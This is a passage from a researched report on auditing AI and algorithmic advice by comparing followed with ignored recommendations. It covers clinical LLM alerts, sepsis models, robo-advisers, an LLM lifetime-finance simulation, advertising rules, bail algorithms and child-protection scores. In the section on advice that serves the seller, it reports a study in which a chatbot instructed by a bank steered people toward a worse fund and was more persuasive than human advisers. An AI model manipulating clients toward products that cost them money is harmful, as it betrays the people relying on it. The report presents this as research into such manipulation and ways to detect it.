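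Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They mention a calculation that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Their conclusion that the tool "was safe" also goes too far, because 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the tool and 17 without it are too few to rule out rare harms, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

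The notes improved again. In 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, officers with the tool had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear difference in the use of particular treatments, such as antibiotics for fever or drugs for high blood pressure. Some of those comparisons were small, and only 59 patients received malaria drugs. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

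### A thousand serious alerts

The trial also produced something close to a small shadow ledger, because the panel judged both the advice and the officer's response for 1,000 red alerts.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
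| Was the officer's response justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The advice was at least mostly safe in 91.8% of cases, but the panel considered only 28.4% of the officers' responses justified. Officers ignored only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who had followed the advice fully or partly. A log that counted partial following as "followed" would show 77% compliance, and that figure would include most of the unjustified responses.

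The panel considered the advice definitely or mostly safe in at least 150 of the 232 ignored alerts. Some safe and appropriate advice, such as to take a temperature again, rarely changes what happens to the patient, so this count doesn't show how many patients were worse off because an alert was ignored. The panel members could also see the AI's advice when they judged the officer's response, which may have biased them towards the AI's advice.

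An audit of the tool's first version shows how such judgements can mislead. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to click a button to get advice. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those (58%) the officer appeared to adopt it at least partly. Beneficial advice reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 visits, which the paper counts as 22% of the cases where the advice was beneficial. The paper concludes that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on beneficial guidance.

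That conclusion is doubtful. The researchers rechecked the harmful advice that reviewers had classed as a major concern and found that most of it involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer who did nothing would therefore count as adopting the harmful advice, whereas adopting beneficial advice meant changing the plan. Officers made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of visits, so inertia alone could explain much of the gap. Comparing each final decision with the officer's first plan would distinguish advice that introduced a mistake from advice that failed to catch one.

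### From judgements to estimated outcomes

The first step in estimating outcomes from the 1,000 judgements would be to link each alert to the patient's result after 14 days. Outsiders may soon be able to try this, because Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the officers' notes, the tool's advice, the patients' outcomes and the experts' ratings, with names removed, within a year of publishing the trial.

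The link alone would not be enough, because the sample probably includes too few treatment failures. If treatment failed for 2% of these patients, as it did in the whole trial, the 1,000 alerts include about 20 failures and the 232 ignored alerts about five. Bounds on the failure rate under full compliance would not help either. Officers followed the advice in full in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, so the bounds would be 80.5 percentage points apart.

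A comparison group would be more useful, and researchers could build one from the trial's existing notes. Officers without the tool wrote their notes in the same records system, so researchers could run the same model and prompt on them and mark the visits in which a red alert would have appeared. They could then estimate the offer effect for serious alerts by comparing failures in those visits with failures in visits where officers saw a red alert.

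The two sets of visits would have to match. The tool responds while officers are typing, so researchers would need the notes as they stood at the same point in each visit, before any advice had changed them. Officers who had learned to avoid red alerts would still trigger fewer of them, leaving a different mix of patients. Researchers would therefore be wise to check the result against the comparison of all patients, which doesn't depend on who triggered an alert.

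The panel could also give probabilities instead of verdicts. For each alert, members would estimate the chance of treatment failure under the officer's plan and under the advised plan, without knowing how the patient fared. If their estimates for the 716 unjustified responses averaged 4% and 3%, following the advice would have prevented about seven failures.

The researchers can check the 4% against what happened. If treatment failed for only 2% of those patients, the panel overestimated the risk by a factor of two, and a rough correction would halve the benefit to between three and four failures. They can't check the 3% this way, but they could test the panel's estimates on the 195 cases in which officers followed the advice in full.

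### Sepsis alerts

From 2018, the records company Epic supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, before outsiders knew how well it worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported.

Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had defined it by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. But other hospitals also got weak results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65, compared with Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83.

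In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

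Most of the new model's alerts are still false alarms. When the cut-off was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, about one in eight to one in four flagged patients had sepsis. The cut-off needed ranged from a score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital can't safely use another hospital's cut-off.

Wong and colleagues also compared the timing of the model's warnings with the moment when clinicians first acted on their own suspicion by ordering antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. In the cases the model caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours earlier, depending on the health system. This comparison does not show whether doctors could have used that time to help the patient.

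The comparison may slightly favour the new version, because its alerts reached clinicians during the study while the old version ran silently. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. An alert for a patient with failing organs might then count as correct partly because it prompted those orders. The effect was probably small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new version went live.

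None of these studies shows that the alerts save lives. The Johns Hopkins evaluation described in the first section came closer. It found lower mortality when staff confirmed an alert promptly, but staff may respond promptly for reasons that also affect survival.

A well-staffed ward will confirm alerts sooner and probably do everything else sooner too. Clinicians may recognise a textbook case at once but hesitate over a confusing one, which can be harder to treat with or without the software. Early deaths can also distort the comparison, because a patient who dies an hour after the alert, before anyone has confirmed it, will make slow confirmation look worse unless the analysts account for this.

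A hospital unwilling to withhold sepsis alerts could randomise reminders instead, for example by paging staff again about a random half of the patients whose alerts nobody has confirmed after 30 minutes.

### Why process measures improve first

A *process measure* records what clinicians do, such as prescribing a drug or writing a complete note. Advice has tended to improve these measures more clearly than patients' health:

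| System | Process measure | Patient outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alerts (Holbrook and colleagues) | Odds ratio for changed prescribing 2.08 (1.01 to 4.27) | Odds ratio for targeted harms 0.86 (0.56 to 1.34) |
| AI Consult, 2025 study | 13% fewer treatment errors | Not feeling better: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without (not significant) |
| AI Consult, 2026 trial | Odds ratio for an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) | Odds ratio for treatment failure 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

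One reason is that errors in notes are common and treatment failures are rare, so a study can measure a change in errors much more precisely. Another is that many errors do no harm, because most patients with coughs and fevers recover anyway.

A large reduction in treatment errors may prevent only a few treatment failures. In the 2025 study, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in fifty such errors leads to treatment failure, the tool would prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits. The trial's range ran from 13 fewer failures to 1 more, so the trial would be unlikely to detect a benefit that small. Neither the trial nor the improvement in notes therefore establishes whether patients benefited.

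Medical decision support does not always improve even process measures, such as how appropriate patients' prescriptions are. *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases* (2026) describes a trial of software-assisted medication reviews that found no clear improvement in this measure. Two other trials of such reviews found no clear reduction in hospital admissions or deaths.

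People who keep a ledger can test whether a process measure is a reasonable stand-in for outcomes. Among patients treated without the tool, they can check whether treatment failed more often when reviewers had found an error, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. If one error in fifty appears to cause a failure, they can estimate that avoiding fifty errors prevents roughly one failure. If failures are equally common with and without errors, the reviewers may be counting mistakes that don't affect patients, at least within the follow-up period.

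## Tracking financial advice

Finance is the easiest field in which to keep a shadow ledger, at least for shares, bonds and funds that trade daily. Their prices are public, so an investor who ignores advice to buy a share can look up what it would have earned. A hospital can only estimate how a patient would have fared on a different drug. Entries about houses or stakes in private companies also need estimates, because these assets have no daily price.

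### Computing a trade that nobody made

Suppose a client has 100,000 in cash earning 3% a year. An AI adviser recommends moving 60% of it into shares, and the client moves 30%. The table shows the client's wealth after a year.

| | Advice followed | What the client did | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares gain 10% | 107,200 | 105,100 | 103,000 |
| Shares lose 10% | 95,200 | 99,100 | 103,000 |

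Stopping halfway costs the client 2,100 in the good year and saves 3,900 in the bad year. The advice is the same in both years, so neither result shows whether it was sound.

The ledger's keepers have to decide which trade date to use and how to count fees and taxes before they know the result. If the advice arrives in the evening and the share opens 4% higher the next morning, a ledger that uses the evening price credits the adviser with a gain that no client could have made. Fees and taxes also differ between the columns. A 0.5% fee takes 300 from the first column, where 60,000 is moved, and 150 from the second, where 30,000 is moved. Selling an old holding at a profit may also trigger a tax bill that an investor who did nothing could defer.

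Cash flows can make a sound recommendation look costly. Suppose a client puts 100,000 into a fund that gains 10% in six months, then adds another 100,000, and the fund then loses 10%. The fund is down 1% for the year, but the client has lost 11,000, mostly because of when the second deposit went in. The ledger should apply that deposit to every column unless the adviser recommended it.

*Risk* matters because a portfolio with 60% in shares will usually beat cash over long periods, whoever recommended it. The choice of *benchmark* can reverse the conclusion. Compared with the cash this client would otherwise have held, the advice did well in the good year and badly in the bad one. Compared with a share index, it was 2.8 points behind in the good year and 5.2 points ahead in the bad one.

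Real audits are just as sensitive to the benchmark. In *Retail Financial Advice* (2014), Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied Canadian households with human advisers. According to a summary by Alpha Architect (2017), the average advised dollar trailed the return expected for its risk by 2.45% a year under one standard model and by 3.34% under another. Costs explain much of either shortfall, since the clients paid 2.57% a year, compared with 1.02% for Canada's largest family of target-date funds.

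### A hundred years of results

Even with all this settled, separating skill from luck using returns takes a very long time. Suppose an adviser's recommendations beat the benchmark by an average of 2 points a year, and the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points from year to year. After n years, the standard error of the average is 10/√n. The 2-point edge equals two standard errors when 10/√n = 1, which takes 100 years. Even then, the adviser would fall short of that threshold about half the time, and an 80% chance of reaching it would take about 200 years.

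A thousand people who receive the same advice in the same year supply little more evidence than one person, because their results all depend on the same market. The keepers learn more quickly from things that vary less than returns, such as costs and diversification. When two funds track the same index, for instance, the market affects both equally, so the difference in fees shows up within a year.

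### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Researchers can also simulate years they have not observed. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulates what would happen to people who followed a language model's advice throughout their adult lives. It compares the results with life-cycle theory, economists' account of how people should spread spending over a lifetime. The theory is broadly that people should save while they earn, draw on their savings in bad years and in retirement, and hold fewer shares as they age.

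The simulation works as follows:

1. About 1,000 American adults each wrote three messages to an AI adviser. They described their finances, asked how much to spend and asked how to invest.
2. The simulation starts with a 22-year-old who has no savings. It picks messages at random from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
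3. GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, replies in 200 words or fewer.
4. A smaller model turns the reply into amounts to spend, save and put into each of four kinds of asset, using fixed rules.
5. The simulated economy supplies the year's pay, job changes and market returns. The next year begins with new messages, and the process continues to age 89 for 1,000 simulated people.

The fourth step turns free-text advice into actions, as coders would, and its rules affect the result. In the paper's example, GPT-5.2 advised someone earning $29,480 to save 15–30% of it. The rules take the midpoint of the range, $6,633, but saving anything from $4,422 to $8,844 would follow the advice. GPT-5.2 also advised starting an emergency fund with $1,000 and building it up to three to six months of essential expenses. The smaller model put $1,000 into safe assets and the other $5,633 into shares, although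 a cautious reader might have filled the emergency fund first.

Following the advice would bring most people closer to the theory. A third of the respondents owned no shares, but more than 99% of people following the advice would. The simulated portfolios averaged about 65% in shares, nearly all of it in diversified funds, and the proportion fell after age 45. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had under $10,000 in financial wealth. Nearly everyone in the simulation had a substantial buffer by age 30, and wealth at retirement came to more than $1 million. Part of the difference arises because the simulation assumes that people follow all of the advice, which real savers don't do.

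GPT-5.2 was too cautious about spending in retirement. Most of its recommended withdrawals stayed within the popular rule of thumb of 4% of savings a year (over 85% of them according to the paper's text, 98.1% according to a chart). Almost nobody following the theory would withdraw so little. To reproduce the advice, the researchers had to assume that people value spending next year about 4% more than spending now.

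The advice also handled job loss badly. When a simulated person lost a job, income fell by about half and so did recommended spending, even for people with plenty of savings. Under the theory, spending barely drops because savings cover the lost income. The researchers then wrote their own detailed prompt, which listed the person's full circumstances and asked for professional advice. With that prompt, the cut was smaller, spending recovered sooner, and the share of withdrawals within the 4% rule fell to 8.8%.

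Better prompts did not improve rebalancing, or trading back to the intended mix after prices move. The simulated portfolios drifted with the market, about twice as passively as those of real investors in an earlier study. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the advice mostly concerned new savings and left existing holdings alone. Their method may also have contributed to this drift, since GPT-5.2 had no memory of previous years and answered a different person's messages each time. A user who returns to the same conversation might get more consistent advice.

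### Who gets the better advice

Choukhmane and colleagues then ran the simulation with messages from one group of people at a time, keeping incomes and market returns the same.

| Whose messages | Wealth at 60 | Amount saved | Share in risky assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rather than high financial literacy | −4.1% | +1.4% (not significant) | −2.4 points |
| No previous use of AI for financial advice | −5.7% | −4.3% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
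| Women rather than men | −4.1% | −0.5% (not significant) | −3.5 points |

The average gaps are about $46,000 for literacy, $100,000 for AI experience and $60,000 for gender, though the literacy and gender gaps are only weakly significant when measured in dollars.

The gender gap could arise because women ask different questions or because the model treats women differently. To find out, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that did not mention gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The model's recommended share in risky assets was 0.92 points lower when a woman had written the message, regardless of the label, and 0.54 points lower when the label was "woman", regardless of the writer. About a third of the difference came from the model's response to the label. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), words like "family" and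 "grocery" were more common in women's messages, and words like "strategy" and "crypto" were more common in men's.

Anyone who keeps a ledger can run this test by resubmitting old cases with one detail changed. It needs no outcome data, because it compares the model's advice on the original and changed versions of each case. Deciding whether a difference is unfair is harder, because it may reflect either a reasonable guess about how much risk someone wants or a stereotype.

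The wealth figures depend heavily on the simulated economy, while the findings about the advice itself, such as how it changes with a gender label, depend on it only through the incomes and savings in the prompts. If shares earned no more than bonds, the wealth gaps by literacy and gender would nearly vanish, because they come from holding fewer shares, but the gap by AI experience would remain, because it comes from saving less. Holding fewer shares also means smaller losses in a crash, so a person with 4% less expected wealth is not necessarily 4% worse off.

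### What clients do with sound advice

Real clients follow financial advice only in part, as the Korean pension experiment showed, and many never ask for it. In 2009, a large German brokerage offered about 8,000 randomly chosen customers free advice, with no commissions, from a portfolio optimiser. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 5% accepted and that they hardly followed the advice. *Good Financial Advice* (2011), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that more than a third of those who accepted acted against the advice, for instance by selling securities they had been advised to keep.

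The researchers computed the portfolios these customers would have held if they had followed the advice in full. German shares would have fallen from 52% of the portfolio to 31%, making the portfolio much better diversified. Following the advice meant replacing 75% of a portfolio on average. That may have discouraged people, although they were turning over 70% of their portfolios every year before the offer.

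Customers with the worst past results were the least likely to accept the offer. A ledger that covers only people who sign up for advice will therefore miss many of those who need it most. It also can't measure the effect of offering advice, which the brokerage could measure because it had chosen at random which customers to approach.

In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied a French robo-adviser, an automated service that recommends a mix of funds for employees' savings plans. It emails investors when their portfolio strays too far from the target, and they decide whether to act. By November 2018, 14,635 (2.3%) of the 646,884 employees who could use the service had subscribed. The researchers calculated what these subscribers would have earned if they had followed every alert immediately and exactly.

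Between September 2017 and June 2021, following the advice immediately would have returned 12.85%, while subscribers actually earned 12.61%. The difference is about 0.05 percentage points a year. Bianchi and Brière's introduction puts it at 0.025, but the cumulative returns fit the 0.054 in their later analysis. They conclude that leaving investors in control cost little on average, which is a fair reading of their figures.

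The result is almost no evidence about whether the target portfolios were good, because the alerts concerned small corrections and ignoring them could not cost much. Investors received alerts in only 8.6% of months, when their actual and target holdings of shares differed by about 6 percentage points. If shares beat the other assets by 10% a year, that gap in those months would change returns by only about 0.05 percentage points a year.

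Results also varied widely around the average. Following the advice would have raised annual returns by at least 4.1 points for the 1% of subscribers who lost most by keeping control, and lowered them by at least 8.7 points for the 1% at the other end. Market conditions mattered more than age or wealth in whether subscribers followed the advice. They rebalanced after 48% of alerts in normal times but only 22.5% during the two market falls of 2018 and 2020. A computed column that assumes clients follow the advice consistently is therefore least realistic in a crash.

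The study's larger claim is that subscribing raised returns by about 2.6 percentage points a year, compared with those of people who began to sign up and then declined. The evidence for this is weaker because people chose for themselves whether to subscribe, and because Brière works for Amundi, which supplied the data. The computed comparison avoids the self-selection problem because it measures each subscriber's results against that same subscriber's alternative.

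Some services trade for their clients, who no longer choose whether to follow each recommendation after sign-up. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, followed more than 55,000 investors who had managed their own investments before joining such a service at Vanguard. The share of their wealth in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, and their Sharpe ratios rose by 16.1%, mostly because risk fell. Fund charges dropped from 0.23% to 0.10% a year, but the service costs most clients another 0.30%, so their total costs went up. Rossi and Utkus call these results descriptive because investors chose when to join.

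They also argue that advice works only if it is carried out automatically. The results for the German customers support that view. The results for the French subscribers suggest a milder version, in which regular prompts achieve nearly as much among people who have already decided to take advice. Part of the benefit depends on the investor's starting portfolio. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, found that a robo-adviser reduced volatility and improved returns for investors with poorly diversified portfolios.

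A shadow ledger can compute how an automatically managed account would have performed for an investor who never signed up for one. *Automated Financial Management* describes data from an online tool that paired each ordinary brokerage account with the automatically managed account its owner could have had.

### Advice that serves the seller

The German brokerage's advice was free of commissions, but a bank can instruct its chatbot to promote whatever earns the bank most. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested how well such instructions work. Participants in the online experiment at the University of Bayreuth chose how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods, and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same invented index.

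Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For each purchase of x units, the investor keeps a multiple of:

A: (x − 2) × 0.91  B: (x − 6) × 0.97

A and B pay the same at x = 66.7. Whatever the index does, A pays more below that value and B pays more above it. Someone who invests 40 keeps 34.58 with A or 32.98 with B, and either amount is then multiplied by the same growth. The computed counterfactual is exact in this case, so luck does not affect how the choice is judged.

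The researchers instructed the chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, to promote one fund chosen at random. When they instead asked the model to identify the better fund, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from the instructions. Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. The table shows how many chose it with advice.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
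|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| AI chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant on commission | 80% | 49% |

The chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers in both directions. In a smaller extra test with self-reported financial advisers, the gap narrowed but did not close. At the German savings bank, by contrast, customers followed advice more often when a banker was involved. Those customers were dealing with their own bank, while the human advisers in this experiment were strangers typing in a chat window.

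Good advice helped most when people were least likely to choose correctly without it. According to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), about 28% of those investing smaller amounts chose correctly without advice, and good advice from the neutral chatbot raised this to more than 74%. Those investing larger amounts were right more than 87% of the time without advice, but under 50% when the AI gave them misleading advice.

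Telling participants that the bank might profit from their choice made no measurable difference. This is worrying for anyone who relies on disclosure, but the disclosure was weak because participants were not told which fund earned the bank its bonus or how large the bonus was. They also had little reason to be suspicious, since the wrong fund would have cost someone investing 40 units only four or five pence on average. A warning that named the favoured fund, with real savings at stake, might work better.

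A ledger that measured only compliance would miss this kind of bias, because most people took the recommended fund whether it was better or worse. The keepers should read the standing instructions saved with each prompt and regularly give the adviser test cases in which one product is certain to leave the client better off. An honest adviser that understands the fees should recommend that product almost every time. This test takes an afternoon and doesn't require clients or a hundred years of returns. Herweg also wants providers to have monitoring and audits that keep AI advice in line with customers' interests.

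### When the advice moves the price

Computed results assume that a trade that was never made would not have changed prices. This is accurate enough for one client buying an index fund, but a buyer placing a large order uses up the cheapest offers first and pays more for the rest. If a share last traded at 10.00 and a large purchase would have cost 10.40 per share on average, a ledger that uses 10.00 overstates the starting value of the investment by 4%.

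Identical advice to many small investors can have the same effect. Suppose a chatbot persuades 2 million users to put $500 each into one company whose shares normally trade at a volume of $50 million a day. Together they want $1 billion of shares, or 20 days of trading. Their buying lifts the price from $10 to $13, and their selling later brings it back to $10. A ledger that uses the peak price shows a 30% gain, but the followers as a group can't collect it, because each can sell at $13 only if someone else buys at that price.

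Financial advice can move the price of the asset it recommends, an effect called performativity. Comparing users who received the advice with a group from whom it was withheld does not solve this problem. If buying prompted by a tip pushed an asset's price up 30% at its peak, users who never saw the tip would have no gain at that point, so the comparison would credit the tip with the full 30%. The ledger's keepers can instead log the total funds of users who received the same advice and the asset's normal daily trading volume. If those funds are more than a small fraction of that volume, the keepers should treat the computed return as unreliable.

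Advice about the overall mix of investments works more slowly. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, market returns are set outside the model, so they would be the same even if every household followed GPT-5.2's advice. In practice, if every household raised its holdings of shares by 20 to 30 percentage points, the buying would push up prices and reduce later buyers' expected returns. The $1 million at retirement is therefore a better guide for one person who follows the advice than for a whole country.

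Shared advice makes portfolios more alike. Before joining the Vanguard service, investors at the 10th percentile had 25% of their portfolio in shares and those at the 90th had 100%. Afterwards, the figures were 40% and 85%. Rossi and Utkus did not test whether this affected prices, but people with similar portfolios and the same adviser are more likely to trade in the same direction at the same time.

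### Advertising results that nobody earned

A firm whose ledger shows good results will want to publish it, but American rules limit how it can do so. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Marketing Rule for investment advisers in December 2020. Troutman Pepper (2022), a law firm, explains that the rule defines *hypothetical performance* as results that no portfolio of the adviser actually achieved. This includes model portfolios, projections and backtests (applying a strategy to past prices). The "advice followed" column in a ledger fits the definition whenever no client followed the advice.

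Under the SEC's Marketing Rule, advisers may advertise hypothetical performance if they have policies to ensure that it suits the intended audience's likely finances and goals, and if they give readers enough information to understand it. They must also show performance after fees. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *SEC Staff Issues Two New FAQs on Marketing Rule* (2026) explains that advisers can deduct either the fees that clients paid or, under certain conditions, a model fee. Most enforcement actions under the rule have involved hypothetical performance, according to the Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*.

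The definition covers both backtests and sealed ledgers. Backtests deserve more suspicion, because a designer can try many strategies and advertise the one that happened to work. Fixing a ledger in advance makes this much harder, but its followed column still shows returns that no client received. The rule governs advertisements, so it doesn't stop a firm from computing these figures for its own use.

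Brokers face a stricter rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which generally bars them from projecting performance in communications with the public. In February 2026, FINRA proposed an exception for projected performance and targeted returns. The exception would be narrower than the SEC's rule, according to Mondaq's *Take Two*, because it would exclude other kinds of hypothetical performance and firms could not send projections to a mass retail audience. Find Know Do's *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications* (2026) reports that a later amendment would require firms to keep records of the source of every projection. The SEC took comments on the amended proposal until 28 July 2026.

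## Tracking advice to courts, agencies and governments

Courts and public agencies make some decisions thousands of times a year, such as whether to detain a defendant before trial or investigate a report of child abuse, so analysts can compare similar cases. Governments also make large one-off choices, such as where to set interest rates during a particular burst of inflation. No other case closely resembles such a choice, so any estimate of what a different one would have produced depends heavily on a model or on forecasts recorded beforehand.

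### Judges who override a bail algorithm

The Dane County bail trial covered one judge, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

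The study compares the algorithm alone with judges who have already seen its advice, so it can show what the judges' overrides add, but not whether judges do better with the algorithm than without it.

A judge who detains more people may see less misconduct among those she releases simply because she takes fewer risks. To separate caution from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, the comparison was with the 85% whom the algorithm rated safest. But the judge had detained some of those people, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers used differences between judges to fill the gap:

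1. The court's rota assigned cases almost at random among judges within a shift, so the judges saw similar defendants on average.
2. A judge who released everyone would reveal the misconduct rate for all defendants. Some judges came close.
3. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. In an invented example, judges who release 80%, 90% and 96% of defendants see misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 13.6%. The trend reaches 14% at full release.
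4. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The 90% estimate holds up fairly well. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. Bounds that ignored the differences between judges would have been too wide to be useful, putting the share anywhere from 0% to 98%.

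Angelova and colleagues also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the standard error is 14 points and the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges.

### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The researchers then divided all 62 judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, but the high-skill judges made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, the high-skill judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

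Low-skill judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Experience, gender and political party made no clear difference.

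The high-skill group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so even a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse would qualify. The review *Man and machine* (2026) also notes that 62 judges is a small sample and treats the evidence about how they used information as suggestive.

Judges' skill persisted. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's, based on the first half of their cases, was about 0.7 points above it in the second half. A court could use such results to design training, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to justify rewarding or disciplining them.

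Judges may also follow advice for their own reasons. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed. Albright similarly suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can perhaps share the blame with the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. A court's ledger should therefore record who decided each case, how the case reached them and when they next face election.

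### Child-protection scores

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised child protection trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm used each family's past records to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. The software hid the score for a random half of families, so researchers could compare what staff did with and without it. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

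When teams could see the score, the share of children with hospital visits for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%, which implies a drop from roughly 21% to 15%. Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, so the study avoids the problem of selective labels.

The teams investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a family's history and let them focus more on the new allegation. A log of how often they followed the score would not have shown this benefit.

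The effect is surprisingly large, given that only about 30% of reports led to an investigation. If those investigations explain the whole 6-point fall, at least one in five must have prevented a child's hospital visit. Many families were reported again during the trial, which gave teams more chances to help, but the result still needs replication before other counties expect a similar effect. The main hospital results also cover only the 3,431 children reported in the first year. This restriction was not in the original plan, though the full sample gives similar results.

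*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports an encouraging newer trial, which randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Some of that reduction may have come from the foster placements themselves, since a child who has left home is less likely to be the subject of another report about that home. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

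The effect of showing staff a score can also fade. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a western US county whose software could display a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 records, it compared how decisions changed in the two sets of meetings after the score was introduced. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports, but the effect was small and weakened over time. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool, so evaluations by other teams would be especially valuable.

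### When the score is wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how child-protection workers respond to bad scores. The fault wrongly set some of the data behind the scores to zero, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those on screen.

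Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation unless a supervisor agreed to skip it. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that should not have had it.

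This study compares cases in which workers followed the score with cases in which they departed from it. Such comparisons are usually misleading, but here both groups can be checked against a corrected score that the workers could not see. The corrected score is still only a prediction, and the study has no direct measure of harm to children. Among families scored 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that the workers had good reasons for departing from the score, although the figures cover only families they chose to investigate.

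The workers could still look up the underlying records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might be slower to notice a fault. If a ledger stores both the displayed score and its inputs, an agency can repeat this check whenever it finds a mistake in its software.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. Its warnings were accurate but may not have helped anyone. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

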